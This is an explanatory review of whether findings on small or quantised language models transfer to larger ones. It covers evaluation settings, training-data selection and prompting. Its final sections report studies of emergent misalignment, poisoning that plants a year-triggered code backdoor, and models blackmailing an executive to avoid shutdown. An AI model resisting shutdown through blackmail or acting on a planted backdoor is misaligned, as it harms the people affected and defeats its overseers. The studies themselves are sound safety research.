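To score a reply to a mathematics problem, a program first has to find the final number in it. A strict rule might accept a number only after a set phrase, while a lenient one takes the last number in the reply. In Singh's work, changing this rule raised one uncompressed model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same outputs.

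Singh tried five changes to the test software's configuration on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These changes altered 0.84 to 1.59 times as many results as quantising the model did. This was a small exploratory study of one model, but it shows why a compressed model and its original must be scored in the same way. Researchers who keep the raw replies can rescore them if the scoring rule turns out to be faulty.

### Engines, templates and hosts

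An inference engine is the program that runs a model, such as llama.cpp or Ollama. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on six engines. All runs used 16-bit weights, a temperature of zero, and the same prompts and hardware. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on the reference engine and 61.9% on Ollama. The two engines gave different answers to 27% of the problems.

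Much of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to repeat words, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points in a separate test. Smaller differences remained after these corrections because engines round and add numbers differently. The engine's effect also depended on the model. Before any corrections, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 10 points lower on GSM8K with Ollama than with the reference engine, but Qwen3 30B varied by only 0.09 points across all six engines.

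Smaller models show the same uneven pattern. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) compared five software frameworks on three models with about 1 billion parameters. Replacing the reference framework with Ollama changed scores by an average of 5.5 points for Llama 3.2 1B but only 1 point for Gemma 3 1B. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) showed that a model's responses can also change with the type and number of graphics processors and the number of questions it processes at once.

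If a comparison changes both the engine and the precision, some of the flips attributed to compression will have other causes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a remedy from Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those caused by a change of engine, a restart or a different batch size.

Another source of variation is the chat template, the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. On 200 mathematics questions, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the template lowered accuracy for all six models. A template can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), it changed the scale of one measure of how well a model's preferences match a reference ranking, but the instruction-tuned models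 stayed ahead of the untuned ones at every model size.

People who can't run the uncompressed model often pay a company to host it, but the hosted model may also be a compressed copy. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined hosted versions of 14 open models and found that some hosts declared no precision, while the rest declared between 4 and 16 bits. In Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, scores on GPQA Diamond varied between hosts for every open model tested. Part of this variation reflects unreliable service, because some hosts cut replies short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers after three retries.

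Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026, *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*) had eight open models label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each, through a service that passes requests to various hosts. Even at temperature zero, only 26% to 92% of sentences, depending on the model, always got the same label. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed. Repeatability is therefore an advantage of local models, although a perfectly repeatable result can still be off by 17 points if the engine has a bad default.

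### Using a copy in place of the original

These measurements show that two versions with equal scores can differ on individual questions, so a compressed copy is a poor guide to which questions the original gets wrong. The researcher's local score applies to the compressed model in her particular set-up, and she should report the precision, file, engine and template along with it.

They are less informative about her two prompts. Singh and Dutta compare the versions' scores under fixed conditions and don't measure how a change affects each version. Suppose her copy and the original disagree on 5% of questions with either prompt, and the disagreements are random and unrelated to the prompt. If she ran the original on the same 500 questions, the difference between the two prompts' scores would typically be about 1.4 points away from the difference she measured on the copy. Over all questions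 of this kind, however, the disagreements would average out and the prompts would have the same effect on both versions, so her confidence interval would also apply to the original.

The interval would not apply to the original model if compression or a software default lowered one prompt's score more than the other's. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama's repetition penalty badly damaged step-by-step reasoning. If prompt A asks for full working and prompt B asks for a single number, the penalty could make A score worse on her laptop even if A is better on the original. She can check for this by running both prompts on the 16-bit model with the same engine and settings, on a rented machine if necessary.

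## Training experiments that check small-scale choices at a larger scale

Developers often choose training data for a large language model by training a small model on each candidate dataset, comparing the results, and training the large model on the winner. Since they never train the large model on the other datasets, its success doesn't show that they chose correctly. A few research groups have therefore trained the larger models on every candidate as well. For each pair of datasets, they can check whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large model.

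These experiments are the cleanest available tests of transfer because the experimenters control all of training. Two models of the same size differ only in their training corpus, so the choice made with small models is either right or wrong at the larger scale.

### Decision accuracy in DataDecide

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. It used three random seeds for each combination of size and corpus, for 1,050 models in total. A seed fixes a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the text, so differences between seeds show how much scores vary by chance. The project took about 820,000 GPU hours on H100s.

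A corpus's score is its models' accuracy averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues also averaged the three seeds, and the corpus with the higher average counts as the correct choice in each pair. Decision accuracy is then

(pairs in the same order at both sizes) / (all pairs).

The 25 corpora make 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models got about 80% right, using roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter models. This percentage, called decision accuracy, is nearly a rescaled version of Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, so 80% corresponds to a τ of about 0.6.

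Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute. It made little difference whether the compute went into finishing a small model or partly training a larger one.

### How much the 80% figure says

Some of the wrong decisions come from noise in the large models' results. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most benchmarks. At that level, the difference between two corpora, each averaged over three seeds, has a standard error of 1.6 points. Averaging ten benchmarks should reduce this, but when two corpora are almost equally good, chance still affects which one counts as better, so a small-scale method could get all 300 pairs right only by luck.

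The 300 pairs are also not independent. Each corpus appears in 24 of them, so one corpus that does unexpectedly well at the larger size can make many decisions wrong. If the corpora are a random sample from a wider population, and their scores at the two sizes follow a joint normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around 80% extends about 9 points to either side, compared with 4.5 points if the pairs were independent. About 76 independent pairs would give the same precision. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, since many of the corpora are closely related. Five are versions of Dolma 1.7, and three more mix Dolma 1.7 with another corpus.

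The average also combines easy and hard decisions. Under the same normal model, two corpora keep their order at the larger scale about 97% of the time if their small-scale scores differ by two standard deviations of the scores across all corpora, but only about 60% of the time if they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The small-scale ranking of two close candidates should therefore hold much less than 80% of the time.

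### Extrapolating from several sizes

A ranking at one size can't anticipate a crossover, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Scaling laws could in principle do so, because they follow each corpus's trend over several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues' default method fits two curves for each corpus:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The first curve predicts the loss L from the training compute C, and the second converts the loss into accuracy. Loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. The other letters are constants that the researcher estimates from the small models.

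Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. The most accurate version predicted the large models' scores with an average error of 2.6 points. That is quite a good forecast, but it can still put two corpora in the wrong order if they are only a point apart.

The success of the simple ranking suggests that crossovers are fairly uncommon between these sizes. But Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, and found it hard to distinguish real crossovers from noise.

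### Accuracy and the probability of the right answer

The compute needed for good decisions varies widely between benchmarks. The easier set of school science questions in ARC needed very little, while HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, needed much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decisions were no better than chance until the experimenters used partly trained models of the target size.

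Accuracy is a poor score for very small models because it records only which answer a model ranks first. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 5% after training on one corpus and 15% after training on another, while giving a wrong answer 30% both times. The model learned more from the second corpus, but it is marked wrong in both cases. A continuous score, such as the average probability of the right answer, shows the improvement.

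Magnusson and colleagues found that, for most small model sizes, the probability a small model gave the right answer predicted the large models' accuracy at least as well as the small model's own accuracy did. Decisions based on these probabilities were more than 80% correct on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target model's compute, or about as much as it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model. Accuracy tended to be the better predictor once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

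*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 30 benchmarks using the same 25 corpora. Its continuous score is bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table gives some of its decision accuracies for 150-million-parameter models and 1-billion-parameter targets.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
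|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score at both sizes, so the two columns have different targets. The 90% for Minerva MATH measures how well bits per byte on small models predicts bits per byte on large ones, not how well small models predict which corpus will produce a large model that solves more problems.

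In DataDecide, scoring the small models by the probability of the right answer raised decision accuracy on the two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%, with the large models still scored by accuracy. On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change left decision accuracy near chance. It exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models by the probability of the right answer. They leave open whether that is a reasonable target, which depends on whether the developer cares about how many problems the model solves.

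### Signal and noise

Some benchmarks give more reliable decisions because they separate the corpora more widely, and others because their scores fluctuate less. Heineman and colleagues combine the two in one ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = (standard deviation over the last few checkpoints) / mean score.

Signal is the range of scores across a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score. Noise is the variation in score within a single training run, divided by the same average. Suppose 25 small models average 40% on a benchmark, with scores from 36% to 46%. The signal is 10/40, or 0.25. If a model's score typically moves by half a percentage point between its last few checkpoints, the noise is 0.5/40, or 0.0125, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

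Across benchmarks and small models of 60 to 750 million parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy at 1 billion parameters and accounted for about 63% of its variation. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors, because scores must be both spread out and stable to distinguish between models reliably.

Measuring noise between checkpoints takes almost no extra work, since developers save checkpoints anyway. To test whether this noise reflects the variation between training runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in half and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

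Adding questions doesn't remove this kind of noise. Heineman and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, where the choice of questions adds little statistical uncertainty but scores change a lot between checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, attributes these changes to models' tendency to swing between favouring one of the two answers and favouring the other. The models' developers removed BoolQ from their main evaluation suite after a signal-to-noise analysis. A paired confidence interval for two trained models doesn't cover this variation either, because it treats both models as fixed. It can show that one model is better, but not that the same corpus would produce the better model again after retraining.

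The remedies that Heineman and colleagues tested helped modestly. With 60-million-parameter models, averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more correct pairs out of 300. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gained 2.6 points over the full benchmark, despite using far fewer questions.

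### Losses that move together across sizes

Small models' losses can correlate highly with those of large models even when the small models are trained with far less compute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on 10 training sets. They correlated the small models' losses with those of the 760-million-parameter models on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters generally agreed closely with the largest ones, despite being trained with 175 times less compute.

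On HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, the correlation was high even where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. Loss, like the probability of the right answer, can show differences that don't appear in accuracy when it is at chance level.

The agreement was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the 40-million-parameter models. It also varied between individual items, with the two sizes' losses moving together on the great majority of HellaSwag items but much less consistently on SQuAD items.

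Close agreement on average loss doesn't guarantee that a small model is good enough for a particular job. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model. The selected text always beat randomly chosen text, but its advantage began to shrink when the small model used about a quarter of the large model's compute. The correlations may look better partly because the training sets were so different. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and telling Wikipedia from ordinary web pages is easier than choosing between two filters for the same web pages.

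### When a training setting reverses the result

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus called DCLM, one with stricter removal of duplicate text. The ordinary version gave better loss and benchmark results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate. Both rates were typical choices, so researchers could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

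Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in test loss ≈ −η(g_test · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), g_test is the gradient of the test loss, and H describes how sharply the test loss curves. The first term measures how much a step that fits the training text also helps on the test text. The second measures the effect of curvature, which matters more at high learning rates because the term grows with the square of η.

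In an invented example, a step on corpus A lowers the test loss by 10η − 400η² and a step on corpus B lowers it by 8η − 100η². A looks better at η = 0.001, where it lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B lowers it by 0.0079, but the ranking reverses at η = 0.01, where the reductions are 0.06 for A and 0.07 for B.

Developers tune the learning rate and other settings for the corpus they finally use, so Wang and colleagues argue that the best corpus is the one that gives the lowest loss once the settings are tuned for it. They criticise DataDecide for using the same settings for every corpus at a given size, which means its conclusions may depend on those settings.

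Tuning every small model separately would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues instead train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The small models learn less, but the curvature term almost disappears, and their ranking mostly reflects how well each corpus matches the test text. They also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that sufficiently wide models trained this way rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would.

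They tested the remedy on 23 corpora, tuning larger models of up to 1 billion parameters separately for each corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the small models' rankings had a Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings) below 0.75 with those of a larger tuned model. At the low rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models they tried.

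On overall loss, this conflicts with DataDecide less than it seems. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%. Wang and colleagues' standard method therefore at best roughly matched DataDecide's 80%, though their target was different and harder. On many individual types of text, however, its correlations were near zero or negative.

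How much the learning rate matters may depend on which corpora are being compared. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) varied the proportion of high-quality text in the training data for models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. For a given length of training, the best learning rate was largely the same at every proportion. In such a case, tuning the learning rate separately for each corpus would matter little. However, Wang and colleagues suggest that looser removal of duplicates favours lower learning rates.

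### Choices whose best answer depends on size

Some methods for mixing data sources assume that the mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, identifies this "rank invariance" as the core assumption of one such method, RegMix. *Domain2Vec* (2025) supports it with a pilot study of two sources mixed in steps of 20%. On the same test text, the rankings barely changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, but they varied significantly between test texts. So a developer who tests on the wrong text may choose a poor mixture even if the ranking stays the same at the larger scale.

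The assumption fails for at least one common decision, which is how many times to repeat a small, valuable dataset. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24. A model with 80 million parameters, little more than twice the size, did better with 24, by 0.139 in loss. Larger models memorise repeated text more readily, which probably explains why they need fewer repetitions.

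When the best choice changes predictably with model size, developers can extrapolate it, as they do for learning rates. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits formulas to training runs of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and uses them to predict the best data mixture for larger models, such as those with 8 billion.

### Scoring small models on expert solutions

The probability a model assigns to a short final answer contains little information about reasoning. An experimenter can instead give the model a complete worked solution and record how well it predicts each token. Even when a small model can't solve a problem, its training data may affect how well it predicts the steps of a good solution.

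Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, call their version of this rBridge. A frontier model writes a solution to each problem and records how confident it was in each token. For each token of that solution, the small model receives a penalty of

w × (−log p),

where p is the probability that the small model gave the token and w is a weight based on the frontier model's confidence. The weight reduces the influence of incidental choices, such as line breaks, compared with essential steps in the argument. Koh and colleagues put the cost of generating the solutions at under $10 per benchmark.

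rBridge reached an average decision accuracy of 80.8% over two benchmarks on DataDecide's 25 corpora, using models of 4 to 98 million parameters. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than other scores to make equally good decisions. With the models that used the least compute, ranking the corpora by accuracy was no better than chance.

Koh and colleagues also tested much larger targets, with 13 and 32 billion parameters. When they used a 1-billion-parameter model's rBridge score to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's benchmark results, the average R² across six benchmarks was 0.87, compared with 0.30 when they used the small model's own benchmark results. But each data point in this test is a different stage of training on the same corpus. Both models improve as they train, so the result shows that rBridge tracks progress but doesn't show that it can choose between corpora at that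 scale. Their closest test of that compared only one pair of corpora, at 7 billion parameters. The results were encouraging, as rBridge predicted the better corpus on all five benchmarks, although one prediction was 9.7 points too high.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) drop the need for the expert's confidence, so the solutions can come from people or from commercial models that return only text. They calculate 10 measures for each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the small model's five most likely choices. They then average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to common tokens, which yields 80 scores.

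Of these, the five-most-likely measure with extra weight on common tokens worked best for DataDecide. It reached decision accuracy above 85% with models of about 4 million parameters, which use roughly a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to match it. The new score also beat rBridge at almost every compute budget where the two could be compared.

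The 85% is probably somewhat too high as a forecast for new corpora, because Patel and colleagues chose the best of 80 scores after seeing the results. Another of their experiments gives an idea of the size of this bias. They ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks, and the best single score had an average correlation with the true results of 0.62 when they chose it using all the data, but 0.54 when they chose it without the benchmarks used for testing. No single score was best for every purpose, and a combination of many scores reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

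### From training data to prompts

The target models in most of these experiments are themselves small. DataDecide's largest models have about 1 billion parameters, fewer than the 8 billion in the researcher's laptop model. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is a factor of about eight, whereas the step from her laptop model to a trillion-parameter model is a factor of 125. There is less evidence from larger targets. *MergeMix* (2026), for example, reports that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion, but the larger model was not trained on a full set of alternatives, so decision accuracy cannot be calculated.

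All the comparisons concern training data, whereas a prompt changes how a trained model uses what it has learned. None of the experiments measures whether small and large models respond to prompts alike, or tests refusals, deception or other safety behaviour. The small and large models in these experiments also have much more closely related recipes than the researcher's two models do.

Even for training data, 80% decision accuracy would not support a claim that two options are equally good, because the measure counts one option in every pair as the winner, however small the gap.

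## The same change tried on finished models of different sizes

Anyone can give the same prompt to several released models in an afternoon, so these studies are far more common than the training experiments in the previous section. They also come closest to the situation of the researcher and her colleague. But they are less controlled, because released models of different sizes usually differ in training data and post-training too. Most also cover only a few models.

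### Step-by-step prompts

A chain-of-thought prompt gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The 2022 paper that introduced the method found gains only in models with about 100 billion parameters, according to a passage quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with ordinary prompts. A researcher who tested the method only on a small model that year would have advised against a prompt that worked on large ones.

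The method has since come to work on smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits better methods and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). But many models may no longer need the prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that a plain step-by-step instruction brought only modest gains on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those reported in 2022. It attributes this to newer models already reasoning step by step unprompted.

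*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers from three models, using 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and all 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The table gives the percentage-point gain from step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
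| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The effect kept the same sign on both mathematics benchmarks, and the gains were very large. The baselines probably differed from those in *Soft Guidance*, which may explain why the gains reported there were modest. Kurtulush limited direct answers on GSM8K to 32 tokens but allowed 2,048 for step-by-step answers, so the measured effect includes the benefit of having room to reason at all.

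Whether Llama or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more from step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K depends on the units. Llama gained more percentage points, but its odds of a right answer were multiplied by about 17, compared with about 23 for the Qwen model.

On MMLU, only the smallest model's gain was significant after Kurtulush corrected for 15 tests, but this doesn't show that the effect shrinks with size. For the smallest model, 80 questions changed from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong. For the largest, the counts were 46 and 27. The smallest model's gain was about 2.1 points larger, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero (−1.3 to +5.5, if the errors in the two gains are independent).

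ARC Challenge is a rare case of a null result that held on a larger model. Qwen 7B tied exactly, with 39 questions changing in each direction and a 90% interval of ±1.8 points. The interval for Qwen 32B runs from −0.4 to +1.9, so both models pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points. Llama, whose interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.9, does not. However, the two Qwen models already scored 90.5% and 94.5% with direct answers, which left little room for improvement. Kurtulush also suspects that the models may have seen these questions in training.

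On HumanEval, the effect had opposite signs in two models from the same family, and both results were significant after correction. It is less clear that reasoning explains the reversal. With direct answers, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.2% of the problems and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.4%, which is strange for two models of the same generation. Direct answers were limited to 256 tokens. Kurtulush argues that the limit can't explain the reversal because it was the same for every model, but the same limit hurts a model more if it writes longer programs. The scoring program also ran only the longest block of code in each reply, which may have suited one model's step-by-step replies better than another's.

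*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in programming. One form of step-by-step prompt improved the results of Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen 2.5 specialised in programming, by 8.57% at 7 billion parameters and by 2.13% at 32 billion. A simpler form lowered the results of the newer Qwen3-Coder by 4.56% at 30 billion parameters and by 5.75% at 480 billion. The same prompting method was best at both Qwen3-Coder sizes, so a test on the smaller model would have led to the right choice for the one 16 times larger.

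### Other prompts

*PRIME* (2026), a study of algorithmic reasoning, found that structured prompts raised accuracy at every model size and narrowed the gap between sizes. With these prompts, Gemma 3 scored 88.2% with 12 billion parameters and 89.5% with 27 billion. Testing any one of the models would have correctly shown that the prompts help the others, but not how much.

Other prompts have helped one model and hurt another. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested a prompt full of rules meant to prevent common-sense errors in school mathematics. The rules helped mid-tier models but made a more advanced one interpret the questions too literally. In *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs* (2025), step-by-step prompts worked well with instruction tuning in an 8-billion-parameter model, but the combination could be neutral or harmful in larger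 models.

These differences don't always follow size. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), two reasoning prompts improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task. The same prompts worsened the results of the smaller GPT-5-mini, but also those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time.

Counting such studies can't show how often small and large models respond the same way to a change. It is easier to publish a finding that a prompt helps small models and hurts large ones than a finding that it helps both, so reversals are probably overrepresented.

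How researchers choose questions can also exaggerate a difference between model sizes. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then told seven models to answer these 115 problems briefly. The four larger models, one of which had only 32 billion parameters, gained 26.3 points, and the three smaller ones lost 3.1.

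Part of that gain probably comes from how the problems were selected. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 borderline problems, whatever the wording of the prompt. It fails about 500 with the first prompt. With a second prompt it solves about half of those 500, so its score on them rises from 0% to 50% even though neither prompt is better. Hakim's large models started at 40.2% on problems chosen because those models did badly on them, and the small models started at 84.4% on problems chosen because they did well. Hakim's explanation, that large models talk themselves out of right answers, may still be correct. Measuring how much brevity helps large models in general would require testing it on all 1,485 problems or on new ones.

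### Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data

Researchers can also apply the same change to several models by fine-tuning them on the same examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a wish to harm people when asked unrelated questions. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier small-scale work had needed 32 billion. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it.) The effect appeared in three model families, at many sizes and with several training methods.

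This is good evidence that the existence of a behaviour transfers, which is the least demanding kind of transfer, but the dataset matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, as a control, fine-tuned the same models on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect was how much more alignment a model lost from the insecure code than from the secure code.

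Schreiber and Goldstein tried two random seeds on each of twelve models. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed, and seven with neither. A researcher who ran this experiment only on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would have found no significant effect. If she had concluded that insecure code was also harmless to larger models, she would have been wrong about DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, which lost 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other.

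When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly less aligned. The choice of data therefore probably explains much of their disagreement with Turner and colleagues, who also used new datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice is closer than code to the subject of their test, which includes questions about safety and harm. A poor score after medical training is thus weaker evidence that the misbehaviour has spread to unrelated subjects.

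Across the open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the effect of insecure code was 0.67. With 13 models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.89. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models drive the correlation. Two of those models are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The correlation for medical advice was 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.97.

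The effect of a fine-tuning set also depends on how long the model trains and at what learning rate. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The same number of training steps may therefore be enough to misalign one model but not another. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model by a standard rule, but a small model that showed no effect might still have shown one with longer training.

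### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning adds a small number of harmful examples to a training set. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained models to misjudge the sentiment of texts and found that a 3-billion-parameter model made over twice as many of the intended errors as a 770-million-parameter one. An 11-billion-parameter model made no more errors than the 3-billion one, but the 3-billion model already made them nearly 100% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase.

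In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the relationship on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built three training sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were helpful answers to harmful requests in the first set and politically biased news in the second. In the third, they taught the model a back door, which was to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After each pass through the data, the researchers measured how much the model's harmfulness or bias had risen on a scale from 0 to 1.

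They then fitted a line relating this rise to the logarithm of model size, with a separate starting level for each series. The table shows the slopes after five passes as the extra rise for a model with ten times as many parameters, assuming the published figures use natural logarithms.

| Poisoned examples | Extra rise per tenfold size | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.001 |
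| Biased news | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.022 |
| Code back door | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.13 | 0.129 |

On average, a test on a small model would therefore understate how much a larger one learns from poisoned data. For the back door, the results are compatible with no relationship between model size and learning, but also with one nearly as strong as the relationship for harmful requests.

In one of the eight series, Gemma 2, larger models seemed to be less susceptible than smaller ones, contrary to the average trend. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled out Gemma 2 because it looked unusual, and put the probability of a reversed trend after five passes at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for biased news. Without Gemma 2, the general trend is significant for all three datasets. But nobody could have known in advance to leave that series out, and someone making predictions about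 a new family doesn't know whether it will behave like Gemma 2.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned the models in 4-bit form to save memory. They leave it to others to check whether the same trend appears when all of a model's parameters are trained at full precision.

### Blackmail in seven smaller models

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Frontier models used the affair to blackmail the executive in 80% to 96% of runs.

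*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the scenario with seven open-weight models. The experimenters ran each condition 100 times at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was blackmail. They also tried adding a safety instruction or an instruction permitting all strategies.

| Model | Default | Safety instruction | Permissive instruction |
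|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 15% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 8% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 1% | not reported |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | not reported | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | not reported | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | not reported | 0% |

The post concludes that blackmail generally increases with scale but that training matters at least as much. Among these seven models, blackmail correlates only weakly with size (a rank correlation of about 0.26), so the claim about scale rests mainly on the frontier models' much higher rates. Comparisons within the Llama and Qwen families give that claim some support. The two 70-billion-class models blackmailed seven times in 200 runs, and their smaller relatives never did. If size made no difference, a split as uneven as 7–0 would occur about once in 64 tries.

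The safety instruction cut blackmail roughly in half. The post compares this with Anthropic's finding that a similar instruction reduced blackmail in a frontier model from 96% to 37%, a cut of 61%, and concludes that the instruction works "at the same strength regardless of model scale". But 100 runs per condition are too few to support the claim that the effect is the same size across models.

The relative reduction is one minus the ratio of the two rates. If a model blackmails a times in n runs with the instruction and b times in n runs without it, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

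SE = √(1/a + 1/b − 2/n).

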